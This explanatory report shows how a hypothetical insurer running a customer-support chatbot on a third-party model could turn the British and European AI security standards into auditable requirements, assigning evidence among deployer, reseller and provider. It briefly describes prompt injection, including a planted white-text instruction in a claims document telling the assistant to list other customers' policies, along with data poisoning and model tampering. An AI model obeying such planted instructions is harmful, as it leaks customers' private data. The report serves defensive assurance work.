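# Turning secure AI guidance into auditable assurance when the model comes from a third party

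## Security guidance, assurance and the model supply chain

Security guidance for artificial intelligence (AI) is the advice that governments and standards bodies publish on building and running AI systems so that attackers cannot subvert them, disable them or extract data from them. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. An organisation can follow a great deal of guidance and still have very little assurance, especially when another company made the model its system runs on, because that company holds much of the evidence.

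### The vocabulary, in a restaurant kitchen

"Keep chilled food cold" is a sound guideline, but nobody could use it to decide whether a particular kitchen had complied. Standards and codes break advice like this into numbered statements called provisions, such as "The kitchen shall keep chilled food at 5 °C or below." The word "shall" makes a provision binding on anyone who claims to meet the document, while "should" makes it advisory.

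A control is whatever the kitchen does to meet the provision. For example, a cook might read the fridge thermometer at opening and closing, and throw food away if the reading is too high. The log of those readings, with times and initials, is evidence, meaning a record, document or test result that a reviewer can examine to decide whether the kitchen meets the requirement. An audit is a systematic check of evidence against fixed criteria by someone independent of the work, so the cook who fills in the log cannot audit it. In certification, a recognised body also issues a formal statement that the kitchen meets the standard. Ordinary IT security has schemes like this. Cyber Essentials, which features in *Cyber security codes of practice* from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is the UK government's certification scheme for five fundamental controls.

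The owner has assurance only if the evidence is good. If the cook wrote up the whole week's readings on Friday afternoon, the log gives the owner no assurance.

If the kitchen buys its chicken ready cooked, the log shows only that the chicken stayed cold after it arrived. It doesn't cover how the supplier cooked the chicken or how long the van stood in the sun. The owner can ask for the supplier's records, send someone to inspect, test the chicken on arrival, or simply trust the supplier. An organisation that builds on somebody else's AI model has much the same options, though inspection is usually the hardest to arrange.

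### Between the model and its user

A hypothetical insurer in the EU runs a customer support assistant on its website. A customer asks whether a policy covers a burst pipe. Orchestration software, the program that decides what goes to the model and what happens to the reply, searches the insurer's documents for relevant passages. It combines them with the customer's question and the system prompt, which contains the insurer's standing instructions. The software sends the combined text through a gateway, which holds the access keys, limits traffic and keeps logs, to a cloud reseller from which the insurer buys access to the model. If the model's reply contains a request to look up the customer's policy, the orchestration software runs the lookup and returns the result to the model, which then generates the answer that the customer reads.

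The model provider, further up the chain, is the organisation that developed the model and supplies it to others. The provider in turn relies on data sources, which are scraped web pages, licensed collections and people's ratings of earlier outputs. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that runs the AI system for its own purposes. It chose the reseller, the gateway and the orchestration software, but it had no say in the training data and probably could not name most of it.

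The published documents use other words for these parties. In ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard for AI security, a deployer is a "System Operator" and a model provider is one kind of "Developer". Whoever controls permissions over the data is a "Data Custodian", and one organisation can hold several of these roles. In DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), the British forerunner of that standard, companies that sell models without developing or deploying them are probably out of scope, and DSIT refers them to its more general codes instead. The reseller may therefore have no duties under the AI code, even though every customer question passes through it.

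How much the insurer can check for itself depends heavily on the form in which it gets the model. The assistant uses a hosted model, which the insurer reaches only through an interface. The weights (the numbers that training produced and that determine the model's behaviour) stay on someone else's machines, so the insurer has no file to check. With an open-weight model, the insurer could download the weights and run the model itself. It could compute a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the one the developer published. It could also keep the same copy for as long as it liked. However, open weights reveal little about the data used to train them, and the insurer would have to secure the machines that run the model.

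### What could go wrong with the assistant

Data poisoning means adding malicious data to a training dataset to compromise the system's behaviour. Someone could have poisoned the training data for the insurer's model years before the insurer signed a contract.

Prompt injection is the use of crafted input to make a model produce unintended or harmful output. The input can come from a customer or, in indirect prompt injection, from a document that the assistant retrieves. For example, a repair firm's estimate in a claims file might contain an instruction, in white text, to list other customers' policies.

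Model tampering means that someone alters the model after training, at the provider or at the host, so that customers no longer use the model that was tested.

Data leakage covers any unauthorised disclosure of confidential information. The assistant might show one customer another customer's policy, or a company in the supply chain might store conversations and then fail to keep them secure.

These worries are realistic for a business of this type. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to the UK Parliament, junior technology minister Narayan (2026) described a large study in which the government's AI Security Institute attacked AI agents to find their weaknesses. The study identified tens of thousands of vulnerabilities across sectors including finance and customer support.

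The insurer can control some of the four threats better than others. It can restrict the policy lookup to the logged-in customer's records, so that the white text in the estimate achieves little even if the model follows it. The insurer operates this control itself, and an auditor can test it in an afternoon. The insurer has no comparable control against poisoned training data, because it can test the model's behaviour but cannot inspect the data.

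### From advice to a European Standard

Much of the current guidance derives from *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with partner agencies in November 2023. Several large model providers contributed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agencies aimed the guidelines primarily at organisations that use hosted models or external interfaces, as the insurer does. The guidelines call such organisations "providers", but this report uses the word only for the company supplying the model. They make recommendations for four phases, from secure design to operation and maintenance. Much of the text describes a desirable state of affairs in the second person: you are confident that AI suits the task, you understand the value of your assets.

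DSIT turned this into something closer to a standard. It consulted from May to August 2024, and 80% of respondents endorsed the plan for a code and a later global standard. After the consultation, the UK government added a principle on the end of a system's life, and it published the Code of Practice, which has 13 principles, on 31 January 2025. The Code uses "shall" and "should" as standards bodies do, but DSIT defined "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code".

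The British government then took the text to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, one of three European standards organisations that the EU recognises. ETSI published it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. To become a full European Standard, the specification had to go through consultation and a ballot. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), the feedback came from the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries. ETSI adopted the standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

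EN 304 223 has 13 principles and 72 provisions in five phases.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | Typical matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4 | 26 | Staff training, threat modelling, due diligence on suppliers |
| Secure development | 5–9 | 31 | Asset inventories, supply chain, documentation, testing |
| Secure deployment | 10 | 5 | What users learn about their data and the system's limits |
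| Secure maintenance | 11–12 | 8 | Updates, logging, monitoring |
| Secure end of life | 13 | 2 | Transfer and deletion of models and data |

Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and the other 23 go no further than "should".

The duty to assess outside model providers has become firmer, but none of the three documents that set it out specifies what the assessment must contain or what result would rule a provider out. In 2023, advice from the NCSC and its partners listed a due diligence evaluation of the provider among examples of what a careful organisation considers. Under the voluntary UK Code, the organisation "shall" carry out such an assessment and "should" ensure that the provider adheres to the Code. ETSI kept that sentence in its European Standard and changed only the name of the document.

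DSIT had promised to update its Code to mirror the ETSI text. In January 2026 the trade association techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) that this would happen soon. There is no sign that it had happened by the middle of the year. An archived copy of the Code's landing page from May 2026, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), listed no change since January 2025. Narayan, answering on 10 June, treated the Code and the standard as two documents and mentioned no revision. This matters little in practice, because the two texts differ by only a handful of words across the design and development phases, which contain 57 of the provisions. ETSI did widen the definition of a System Operator to include a system's ongoing maintenance, and it added references to the EU's AI Act. An organisation that has to pick one of the two can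 cite the European Standard.

### Why following the guidance leaves little to audit

When ETSI announced the standard in January 2026, Scott Cadzow, who chairs the committee behind it, said that organisations "can have full confidence" in AI systems that are resilient and secure by design (ETSI, 2026). Such confidence requires someone to check, which the guidance leaves for later. DSIT commissioned a security architect, John Sotiropoulos, to explain how to carry out each provision of the Code. His *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* states that it does not cover how to verify conformity, because standards bodies write a separate specification for that and because the assurance and certification sector has a part to play. ETSI has assigned verification to a companion document, TS 104 216. This division of labour is normal among standards bodies, but it means that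 an organisation can work through the Code and the guide without learning what would count as proof of conformity.

By contrast, Hall writes for DSIT in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* that the European Standard turns principles into "clear, testable requirements" and makes it easier to produce evidence for audits. This is a fair description of part of the standard. It requires Developers and System Operators to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which an auditor can look for on the website. They must also keep an inventory of their assets, and an auditor can pick ten components of the running system and check that they are all listed.

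Other provisions are much harder to audit. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and System Operators to ensure that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks. Suppose two engineers on the insurer's security team spend a week trying to make the assistant reveal other people's policies, find three ways to do it, and fix all three. Four months later, the auditor asks which attacks the assistant withstands, how many attempts the engineers made, what they counted as a failure, and which version of the model they attacked. Nobody wrote this down, because the provision didn't require it. The work probably made the assistant safer, but the auditor can't pass or fail it without a threshold in the provision or a record of the tests.

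Frequency raises the same difficulty. Organisations shall "regularly" review the AI content of their security training, and Sotiropoulos says the word can mean anything from continuous action in high-risk cases to once a year in low-risk ones. That range is sensible for a document that has to serve both hospitals and small shops. But if the insurer last reviewed its training material eleven months ago, the auditor cannot make a finding until the insurer has set and justified its own review interval.

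Better record-keeping would fix much of this, but it would not supply facts that only parties outside the insurer hold. Provision 5.2.5-1 requires developers to assess the security of every model before release, and only the hosted model's provider knows what that assessment involved. In 2023, the NCSC and its partners wrote that users, including companies that build on an outside component, do not typically have the visibility or expertise to evaluate the risks. They concluded that component suppliers should take responsibility for security further down the chain. ETSI addresses the problem in provision 5.1.3-3, which says that where an outside party is responsible for a security risk, System Operators "should attain assurance" that the party can deal with it. This is a recommendation, not a requirement, and the standard does not define assurance.

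## Finding out who holds the evidence for each requirement

Before the insurer can seek assurance, it has to know whom to ask and what to ask for. In a commentary on the 2023 guidelines, the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin observed that a chain of several providers makes it unclear who is responsible for AI security. The insurer has this problem because its contract is with the reseller, but the model provider holds the records the insurer needs most. The insurer can list every component and supplier, then identify who could prove that each provision is met.

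### Listing the components and their suppliers

Provision 5.2.1-1 already requires the insurer to have an inventory of its assets and the connections between them. The easiest way to build it is to follow one customer question from the website to the model and back, listing each piece of software, data and hardware that handles it and the company responsible for each. ANSSI, the French cyber security agency, says that AI supply chains generally rest on computing capacity, on models and software libraries, and on data, so an inventory with nothing in one of these categories is incomplete.

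The insurer's first list will probably leave out a second model, the embedding model that document search often relies on. An embedding model turns passages of text into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meaning. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) applies the provisions to four invented scenarios. One of them, a chatbot built on an outside provider's model, closely matches the insurer's assistant. ETSI tells the chatbot's builder to include embedding models in its supplier checks.

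For each provision, someone at the insurer then answers four questions:

1. Which components does the provision touch?
2. What record would settle whether each of them complies?
3. Which organisation makes that record?
4. Does the insurer have a copy now, and if not, whom would it ask?

Provision 5.3.1-1, for example, requires System Operators to tell users where and how their data will be used, accessed and stored. A customer's question passes through the website, the gateway, the reseller and the model provider's service, so complying with the provision depends on all four. The insurer's privacy notice says that it deletes conversations after 90 days. The insurer can produce the retention settings and a deletion log for the website and the gateway, but it only assumes that the reseller and the provider delete conversations on the same schedule. Nobody had noticed this until someone had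 to write down an answer to the third question.

The table below shows one provision for each part of the assistant. A complete version would cover every provision and every component it touches.

| Part of the assistant | Who runs or supplies it | Provision | What the insurer can show | What others would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Insurer | Log of changes (5.2.4-3) | Version history with dates and names | Provider: changes to any instructions or settings of its own |
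| Orchestration software | Insurer, with outside libraries | Secure supply chain processes (5.2.3-1) | List of libraries, vulnerability scans | Nothing |
| Document search | Insurer, with an outside embedding model | Data sources and limitations (5.2.4-1.1) | List of the documents it searches | Embedding model's supplier: documentation |
| Policy lookup | Insurer | Minimum permissions (5.1.2-6) | Permission settings, a failed attempt to open another customer's policy | Nothing |
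| Gateway | Insurer | Logging (5.4.2-1) | Log of requests and lookups | Nothing |
| Access to the model | Reseller | Protection of sensitive data (5.2.1-4) | Encryption on its own side | Reseller and provider: who can read stored conversations |
| Model | Model provider | Security assessment before release (5.2.5-1) | Its own tests of the assistant | Provider: the assessment of the model |
| Training data | Model provider and its sources | Record of public data (5.2.4-2) | Nothing | Provider: where the data came from and how it used them |

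### Who counts as a developer

ETSI defines a Developer as anyone responsible for "creating or adapting an AI model and/or system". System Operators also include contractors that deploy systems for other organisations. Data Custodians are responsible for both the permissions over data and its integrity. End-users are the customers and staff who use the system, and Affected Entities are people and technologies that it affects only indirectly.

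According to the UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), officials added "adapting" to the definition after consultation to reflect the open-source market, where many organisations modify models they did not make. The definition now also covers the insurer, which did not train the model but wrote the system prompt, chose the documents and built the software around the model.

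In the British Code's table of common cases, DSIT says that an organisation that only uses third-party AI components is likely to be a System Operator, and that one that creates an AI system for in-house use is likely to be a Developer. The insurer has done some of both, so the table leaves its role unclear. ETSI's guide is more helpful because it describes what the chatbot's builder does. The builder logs each change to its prompts with the date, the user and a description, records the sources of the data that the chatbot searches, and tests the application before release. The standard assigns all three duties to Developers alone. The insurer is therefore a System Operator for the whole assistant and also a Developer for the parts it built, while the model provider is the Developer of the model. Where a provision says "Developers shall", an auditor may need evidence from both companies.

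The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides the work differently in its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security controls. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) apply to organisations that develop, train and distribute foundational or fine-tuned models. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) apply to those that build applications on top of models, and make them accountable for controls in their own infrastructure and products. Orchestration is a separate role between the two. The insurer is an application provider here, and writing a system prompt does not change that.

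This split suits the responsibility table better than ETSI's single role does. When planning audits by risk, for example, model providers should concentrate on model development, including the quality of training data, and application providers on integration and on checking inputs and outputs. The split is incomplete, because the Cloud Security Alliance gives both the same instructions for collecting audit evidence. These list training datasets, which an application provider using a hosted model doesn't have. Each provider audits only within its own scope, so the insurer can cross the item out. But it should record that it did so and who holds the datasets, or the audit will omit the question of training data.

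### Sorting the 72 provisions

The insurer can now sort every provision in the European Standard by asking whether its own records and tests could settle compliance for all the parts of the assistant that the provision affects. If they could, the deployer holds the evidence. If they could settle it for only some parts, both the deployer and the model provider must supply evidence. If they could settle it for none, only the provider holds the evidence.

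Two conventions keep the classification consistent. Duties about how an organisation runs itself, such as staff training and incident plans, count only as the insurer's, because due diligence covers how the provider performs the same duties. The reseller's records count as the provider's, because the insurer has to ask for both.

| Phase | Deployer holds it | Both must supply it | Only the model provider holds it |
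|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 19 | 7 (5.1.2-2, 5.1.2-3, 5.1.2-5, 5.1.2-7, 5.1.3-2, 5.1.3-3, 5.1.4-4) | 0 |
| Secure development | 15 | 12 (5.2.1-3.1, 5.2.1-4, 5.2.1-4.1, 5.2.2-2, 5.2.2-3, 5.2.3-4, 5.2.4-1, 5.2.4-1.1, 5.2.4-3, 5.2.5-1, 5.2.5-3, 5.2.5-4) | 4 (5.2.1-4.2, 5.2.4-1.2, 5.2.4-2, 5.2.4-2.1) |
| Secure deployment | 2 | 3 (5.3.1-1, 5.3.1-2, 5.3.1-2.2) | 0 |
| Secure maintenance | 5 | 2 (5.4.1-1, 5.4.1-2) | 1 (5.4.2-3) |
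| Secure end of life | 0 | 1 (5.5.1-2) | 1 (5.5.1-1) |
| Total | 41 | 25 | 6 |

The insurer can prove 41 of the 72 provisions on its own. That figure somewhat overstates its position, because a recommendation to circulate security newsletters counts as much as the record of what went into the model. The test also considers only what each provision literally requires. For example, Provision 5.1.2-4 requires a risk assessment of any outside component, and the insurer can prove that it carried one out even if the provider ignored half of the insurer's questions.

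Some provisions need evidence from both companies even though they seem to concern only the insurer. Under 5.2.3-4, for instance, System Operators shall tell users before updating a model. The insurer can produce every notice it sent, but only the provider has the full list of updates, so an auditor can't tell from the insurer's records alone whether a notice is missing.

Sorting the provisions takes judgement in places. Provision 5.2.4-1.2, for example, says that Developers shall release cryptographic hashes for model components that they make available to others. It belongs with the provider's evidence, because ETSI's guide says that a model provider should supply hashes where a cloud platform hosts the model as a reseller, which is how the insurer gets its model. The hashes would help to show the insurer that the reseller is running the right files, and they exist only further up the supply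 chain. One could also leave the provision out of the count, since the insurer receives answers from the model but never a component, and ETSI marks the provision "Not applicable" to its chatbot.

Provision 5.4.2-3 is harder to assign to one company. It recommends that System Operators and Developers monitor the internal states of their systems where this would help security. If "internal states" means the activity inside the model, only whoever runs the model can record it. ETSI takes this view in its guide. Its examples include hidden layers and attention weights (parts of the model's internal calculation), and the chatbot's builder takes no action because another party operates the model. However, the provision refers to AI systems, and the assistant also has internal states outside the model, such as the passages it retrieved and the lookups it requested. Under that reading, the provision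 needs evidence from both companies, and the totals become 41, 26 and 5. The narrower reading fits ETSI's examples better, and the insurer has to log the lookups under 5.4.2-1 either way.

The sort departs from the guide once, on provision 5.4.2-4, which recommends monitoring a system's performance over time. ETSI has the chatbot's builder do nothing because users' prompts do not train the model, but the provider may change the model for other reasons. The insurer can ask the assistant the same fifty questions every week and compare the answers, so the provision counts among the 41.

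### How open weights and fine-tuning change the sort

If the insurer instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, eleven provisions change category, and the totals become 51 for the deployer, 17 for both and 4 for the provider alone.

| Provisions that move | From | To | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.4-4, 5.2.1-4, 5.3.1-1, 5.5.1-2 | Both | Deployer | Customers' data no longer leave the insurer |
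| 5.2.1-3.1, 5.2.3-4, 5.2.4-3, 5.3.1-2.2 | Both | Deployer | The insurer keeps its own copy and decides when anything changes |
| 5.2.2-2 | Both | Deployer | The provider no longer offers an interface that attackers could use |
| 5.4.2-3 | Provider only | Deployer | The insurer can observe the model's internal states |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Provider only | Both | The provider publishes hashes, and the insurer compares them with its files |

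If the insurer rents the machines from a cloud company, it still needs evidence from that company for the provisions about customers' data. The insurer now has to operate the controls as well as provide evidence for them.

Open weights provide the least evidence about the model's history. Even with them, the insurer needs the provider's account of the pre-release security assessment, and only the provider holds the evidence for four provisions, all of which concern training data at least in part. An insurer mainly worried about poisoned training data therefore gains little evidence by switching to open weights.

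Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on one's own examples, also changes who holds the evidence. If the insurer fine-tuned the hosted model on old claims letters through the provider's interface, it would hold training data of its own and take on more of a Developer's duties. Provision 5.2.1-4.2 would require it to protect the letters if they could be confidential, and 5.5.1-1 would apply if it transferred them to another company. Both companies, rather than the provider alone, would then hold evidence for these two provisions, bringing the totals to 41, 27 and 4. Under 5.2.2-3, the insurer would also have to keep the letters out of the live system, because non-public training data may be present only in training and development environments. ETSI adds in its guide that the builder should log the datasets it used for training and testing, and that Data Custodians should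 approve any deletion or transfer.

Under the Alliance's scheme, fine-tuning could make the insurer a model provider. The definition covers organisations that develop, train and "distribute" fine-tuned models, so an insurer that keeps its fine-tuned model in-house could reasonably argue that it remains an application provider. That argument would be much weaker if it supplied the model to its brokers.

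### What developers must record and what they must hand over

The insurer can use the provider's evidence only if the provider hands it over, so it matters whether the standard says "shall" or "should". Of the 49 provisions that contain "shall", four (5.1.2-7, 5.1.3-1, 5.1.3-2 and 5.2.4-1) also contain "should", so only 45 are binding throughout.

Deployers are required to carry out due diligence on outside providers (5.1.2-7), re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use (5.2.3-3), and test the system before deployment "with support from Developers" (5.2.5-2). However, no provision requires Developers to give that support.

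Developers also have firm duties, but mostly to create evidence. Passing on several of the records a deployer would want most is only a recommendation.

| Record | Developers' duty to create it | Developers' duty to pass it to the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| System design and maintenance plans | Shall (5.2.4-1) | Should (5.2.4-1) |
| Sources of public training data | Shall (5.2.4-2) | Should, as part of the documentation (5.2.4-1 and 5.2.4-1.1) |
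| Security test findings | Shall test (5.2.5-1) | Should (5.2.5-3) |
| Log of changes to prompts and configuration | Shall keep an audit trail that covers models and prompts (5.1.2-3), should log changes to prompts and configuration (5.2.4-3) | Can (5.2.4-3) |

"Can" is weaker still, because it only means that something is possible. A provider could fully comply with 5.2.4-3 by logging every change to its prompts and configuration without showing anyone the log.

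There are exceptions. Developers shall tell System Operators about any threat they identify but cannot resolve (5.1.3-2) and notify them of security updates (5.4.1-1). An external Developer shall also explain how it uses, accesses and stores users' data (5.3.1-1) and provide "all necessary information" to help operators write guidance for users (5.3.1-2). That phrase is broad enough for the insurer to cite when it asks about known failure modes.

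Most of these exceptions help the deployer run the system much more than they help it judge the provider's work. For example, the duty to report unresolved threats covers only those the Developer has found, so the insurer can't tell how thoroughly a provider that reports none has looked.

Providers have some good reasons for withholding detailed test findings. Publishing them could help an attacker, and ETSI recommends that Developers check that a model's outputs do not let operators reverse engineer its non-public aspects (5.2.5-4). These reasons support sharing a summary, or sharing the findings in confidence, but they don't justify leaving sharing optional when the deployer's due diligence is compulsory. The insurer can close part of the gap with a contract clause that makes a "should" provision binding on the provider.

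ETSI's broad definition of a Developer can also mislead an auditor. In the chatbot scenario, the builder meets the recommendation on sharing test findings (5.2.5-3) by reporting the vulnerabilities it found, and its planned fixes, to System Operators. At the insurer, the builder and the System Operators could be two internal teams. An auditor who sees the memo between them could mark the provision as met even though the model provider has shared nothing. The responsibility table should therefore have two entries for 5.2.5-3, one for the assistant and one for the model.

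## Rewriting a guideline as a requirement an auditor can test

The insurer knows from the responsibility table whom to ask about each provision, but most provisions in EN 304 223 don't specify what counts as a good answer. The insurer has to write its own requirements under those provisions, specific enough that two auditors working separately would reach the same verdict.

### From "timely" to 48 hours

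Provision 5.2.3-1 requires Developers and System Operators to follow secure supply chain processes for their software. In his guide to the British Code, Sotiropoulos explains the equivalent provision partly as "timely patching", which is just as hard to audit. For a chatbot built on someone else's model, however, he has the team scan for known vulnerabilities, for example daily, and fix critical ones within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and low-risk ones within 30 days. An auditor can check those deadlines by comparing two dates on a ticket.

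The figures are only examples, and an organisation that adopts them would still need to set a deadline for "high" severity problems, which most scales place between critical and moderate. It would also need to decide when the 48 hours begin. If they begin when the scanner reports the problem, a team whose scanner has been broken for a week gets an extra week. ETSI's guide reprints the figures, but in another of its examples the chatbot's team patches its packages weekly. A team that patches only weekly would miss a 48-hour deadline about five times in seven.

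Here is the insurer's version, split into the eight parts a testable requirement must have. A container image is a packaged copy of a program with everything it needs to run.

| Part | Patching requirement for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The head of the platform team |
| On what | Every outside library and container image in the asset inventory |
| Under which condition | A known vulnerability affects the component, and a fix exists |
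| To what threshold | The fix is live within 48 hours for critical and high severity, 14 days for moderate and 30 days for low, starting when both the vulnerability and the fix are public |
| How often | The team scans every day |
| What record results | Dated scan results and dated deployment records |
| How a reviewer checks it | Picks 20 vulnerabilities from the scan results, compares the dates, and runs a fresh scan of the live system |
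| What counts as failure | Any critical or high fix is late, more than one other fix in the sample is late, or the team has no scan for two days running |

People tend to leave out the last row. Without it, an auditor who finds one late fix among 20 has to decide whether that is a failure or a minor flaw, and another auditor might disagree. The first row needs to name a role rather than "the insurer". Otherwise the auditor doesn't know whom to talk to, and two teams can each assume that the other does the patching.

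SP 800-53, the large catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leaves blanks for thresholds. Control SI-2, for example, requires an organisation to install security updates within a period that the organisation fills in itself. ETSI's provisions have no blanks, so readers can easily overlook that a decision is missing. An organisation could still fill the blank with a period as long as 180 days, so the insurer should write a sentence justifying each number beside it, and the auditor should read it.

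### Examining, interviewing and testing

NIST's manual for assessing those controls, SP 800-53A, gives assessors three methods. They can examine documents, settings and activities, or interview the people who operate a control. They can also test the control by running it under set conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one.

An auditor would want all three for the assistant's policy lookup, which under provision 5.1.2-6 may have only the permissions it needs. Suppose the auditor examines the settings and finds that the lookup can read only the logged-in customer's records. In an interview, an engineer mentions a shared account that can read everything. Developers use it for trials, but it also handled live traffic for one weekend in March, which the current settings don't show. Finally, the auditor logs in as one test customer, asks for another test customer's policy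 and checks whether the lookup refuses.

An interview on its own is weak evidence, because people describe what they are supposed to do. It is most useful for finding out where else to look. With the hosted model, the auditor can examine whatever the provider sends and test the model through its interface, but can interview the provider's engineers only if the provider agrees.

SP 800-53A also splits each control into small statements, which the assessor marks "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The insurer can do the same with ETSI's longer provisions. Provision 5.2.2-5 requires the insurer to create, test and maintain both an incident management plan and a recovery plan, which makes six statements. An insurer that has created and maintained both plans but tested neither satisfies four of them.

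### Working on the day and working all year

A control is well designed if following it as described would meet the requirement. Auditors use the term "operating effectiveness" for whether people actually followed it consistently over time. If the insurer switches on logging the evening before the audit, the control may be well designed but has operated for only one night. A scanner that the insurer has run every day for a year has operated consistently, but the control is poorly designed if the scanner skips container images.

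To judge whether a control works, an auditor needs a complete list of the times it should have worked. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) set this out well for secure development. The auditor interviews the people in charge and reads the policies, then obtains an inventory of every model the provider developed or modified during the audit period. Before drawing a sample, the auditor compares the inventory with training job logs and deployment records. Otherwise, a provider could leave an untested model off the inventory, and no sample would include it.

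The insurer's auditor can do something similar on a smaller scale by taking the list of releases from the deployment system rather than from the folder of test reports. The auditor can then see any release that has no report.

Before the assistant goes live, the auditor has no period of operation to examine, so the first audit can cover only the design and the results of tests run on the day of the audit. The auditor should state this limit in the report.

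ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for systems that change often. Its specification TS 104 008 describes automated, continuous assessment instead. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*, the method translates legal and standards requirements into measurable criteria and monitors them continuously. This would suit the insurer's patching deadlines and log completeness. It would help much less with due diligence, where the difficult part is judging whether a supplier's document answers the question.

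### Re-running evaluations

Provision 5.2.3-3 doesn't specify whose evaluations the insurer has to re-run on a model it intends to use. The insurer can't re-run the model provider's evaluations because it doesn't have them. ETSI's guide recommends a reusable evaluation suite, which is a fixed set of test inputs with rules for scoring the outputs. For the chatbot, however, the guide suggests either independent tests or consulting external evaluations, with a focus on major upgrades. Consulting external evaluations doesn't involve re-running them, and minor upgrades can also change how a model responds to an attack.

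A first attempt at a rewrite might look like this:

> The security team shall run at least 500 test prompts against the model every quarter and file a report.

The number in this requirement measures only how much testing the team does, although the requirement appears testable because it has a role, a number, a frequency and a record. The insurer would comply even if the assistant disclosed other customers' policies in 300 of the 500 tests, as long as someone filed the report. It would also comply if all 500 prompts asked about opening hours. The team could run the tests in January and switch to a new model version in February without testing it until April. The tests would also cover only the model itself, while the serious harm would come through the document search and the policy lookup.

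A better version sets a threshold for the result:

> The head of the platform team shall run the insurer's evaluation suite on the whole assistant before a new model version answers customers, and every three months while that version stays in use. The system prompt, document search and policy lookup shall be configured as in live use. The version passes if no test discloses another customer's data or opens another customer's policy, and at least 95% of answers about cover agree with answers that claims staff wrote beforehand. The head of the platform team shall file every input and output, with the versions of the model, system prompt and suite. The head of security shall sign the report before customers use the version. The reviewer lists every model version in the gateway's log for the audit period, looks for a report signed before each version's first use, and re-runs 20 tests of the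 reviewer's choice. The insurer fails if any version answered customers without an earlier passing report, if a three-monthly run is missing, or if the filed outputs do not support the reported result.

The insurer sets the 95% threshold and should record why it tolerates one wrong answer in twenty, given that human staff also make mistakes. The threshold for disclosure is zero, but meeting it in only ten attempts is weak evidence, so the requirement also needs a minimum number of attempts, which should be higher for rarer failures.

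The reviewer relies on the version name in the gateway's log, which is whatever name the reseller's service returned. Under this requirement, the reviewer can confirm that the insurer tested each reported version, but not that the named model produced the answers.

### Due diligence on the provider

Provision 5.1.2-7 requires due diligence, and ETSI advises the chatbot's builder to do this by asking its cloud, model and other providers for evidence of compliance. An insurer that emails the request has followed this advice even if it never gets a reply.

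The rewrite therefore has to cover what happens to the answers. The insurer can take its questions from the 31 provisions where outside companies hold some or all of the evidence.

> Before the insurer signs or renews a contract for access to a model, and every 12 months, the supplier risk manager shall assess the reseller, the model provider and the supplier of the embedding model. The manager shall ask about each of the 31 provisions and grade each answer "documented", "stated without evidence" or "missing". Answers on four subjects shall be graded "documented": who stores and reads customers' conversations, how the provider assessed the model's security before release, which threats it could not resolve, and how it gives notice of security updates. If any of these is not documented, the insurer shall not sign or renew, or continue beyond 30 days, unless the chief risk officer has approved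 a written justification, a risk assessment and a control that reduces the risk. The reviewer compares the dates of the assessment and the contract, reads the documents behind ten "documented" grades, and asks the manager how they would grade a general statement on a supplier's website. The insurer fails if it signed before the assessment, if a "documented" grade has no document behind it that answers the question, or if an exception lacks any of the three approved items.

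The insurer would most regret accepting a claim without checking it on these four subjects. Security testing is the only one of the four where the standard lets Developers choose whether to share what they know, so the insurer will need the exception most often there.

The exception comes from provision 5.2.3-2 of the standard, under which System Operators that use a poorly documented or poorly secured model must be able to justify the choice in writing. ETSI also requires a risk assessment and mitigating controls, and tells System Operators to share the documentation with End-users, who here include the insurer's customers. The justification can be weak. In ETSI's example, the chatbot's builder picks an interface with limited documentation because it handles many languages well, and supports this with performance benchmarks, which don't show whether the model is secure. The insurer's version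 requires the chief risk officer to see a control as well as the justification.

The advisory half of the provision, on ensuring that the provider adheres to the standard, is harder to turn into a requirement. A provider may never have claimed to follow EN 304 223, and the insurer can't force it to. But the insurer can record, provision by provision, where the provider's documents show that it meets the standard and where they don't.

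An auditor can establish from all this that the insurer asked sensible questions and graded the replies honestly, but the provider's documents could still be wrong.

### Logging what the assistant did

Under provision 5.4.2-1, System Operators must log system and user actions to support security compliance, incident investigations and vulnerability fixes. The provision doesn't specify which actions to log or how long to keep the logs. ETSI suggests that the chatbot's builder log details such as timestamps, session identifiers and response times. It advises against keeping the full text of prompts and replies unless the builder anonymises them or needs them for troubleshooting. The builder keeps the logs in encrypted storage for a year.

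From those details, an investigator could tell that somebody used the assistant at 14:03 and waited two seconds for a reply, but not that white text in a repair firm's estimate caused the assistant to try to open a stranger's policy. It is better to decide first what an investigator would need to know after such an incident, and then choose the log fields that would record it.

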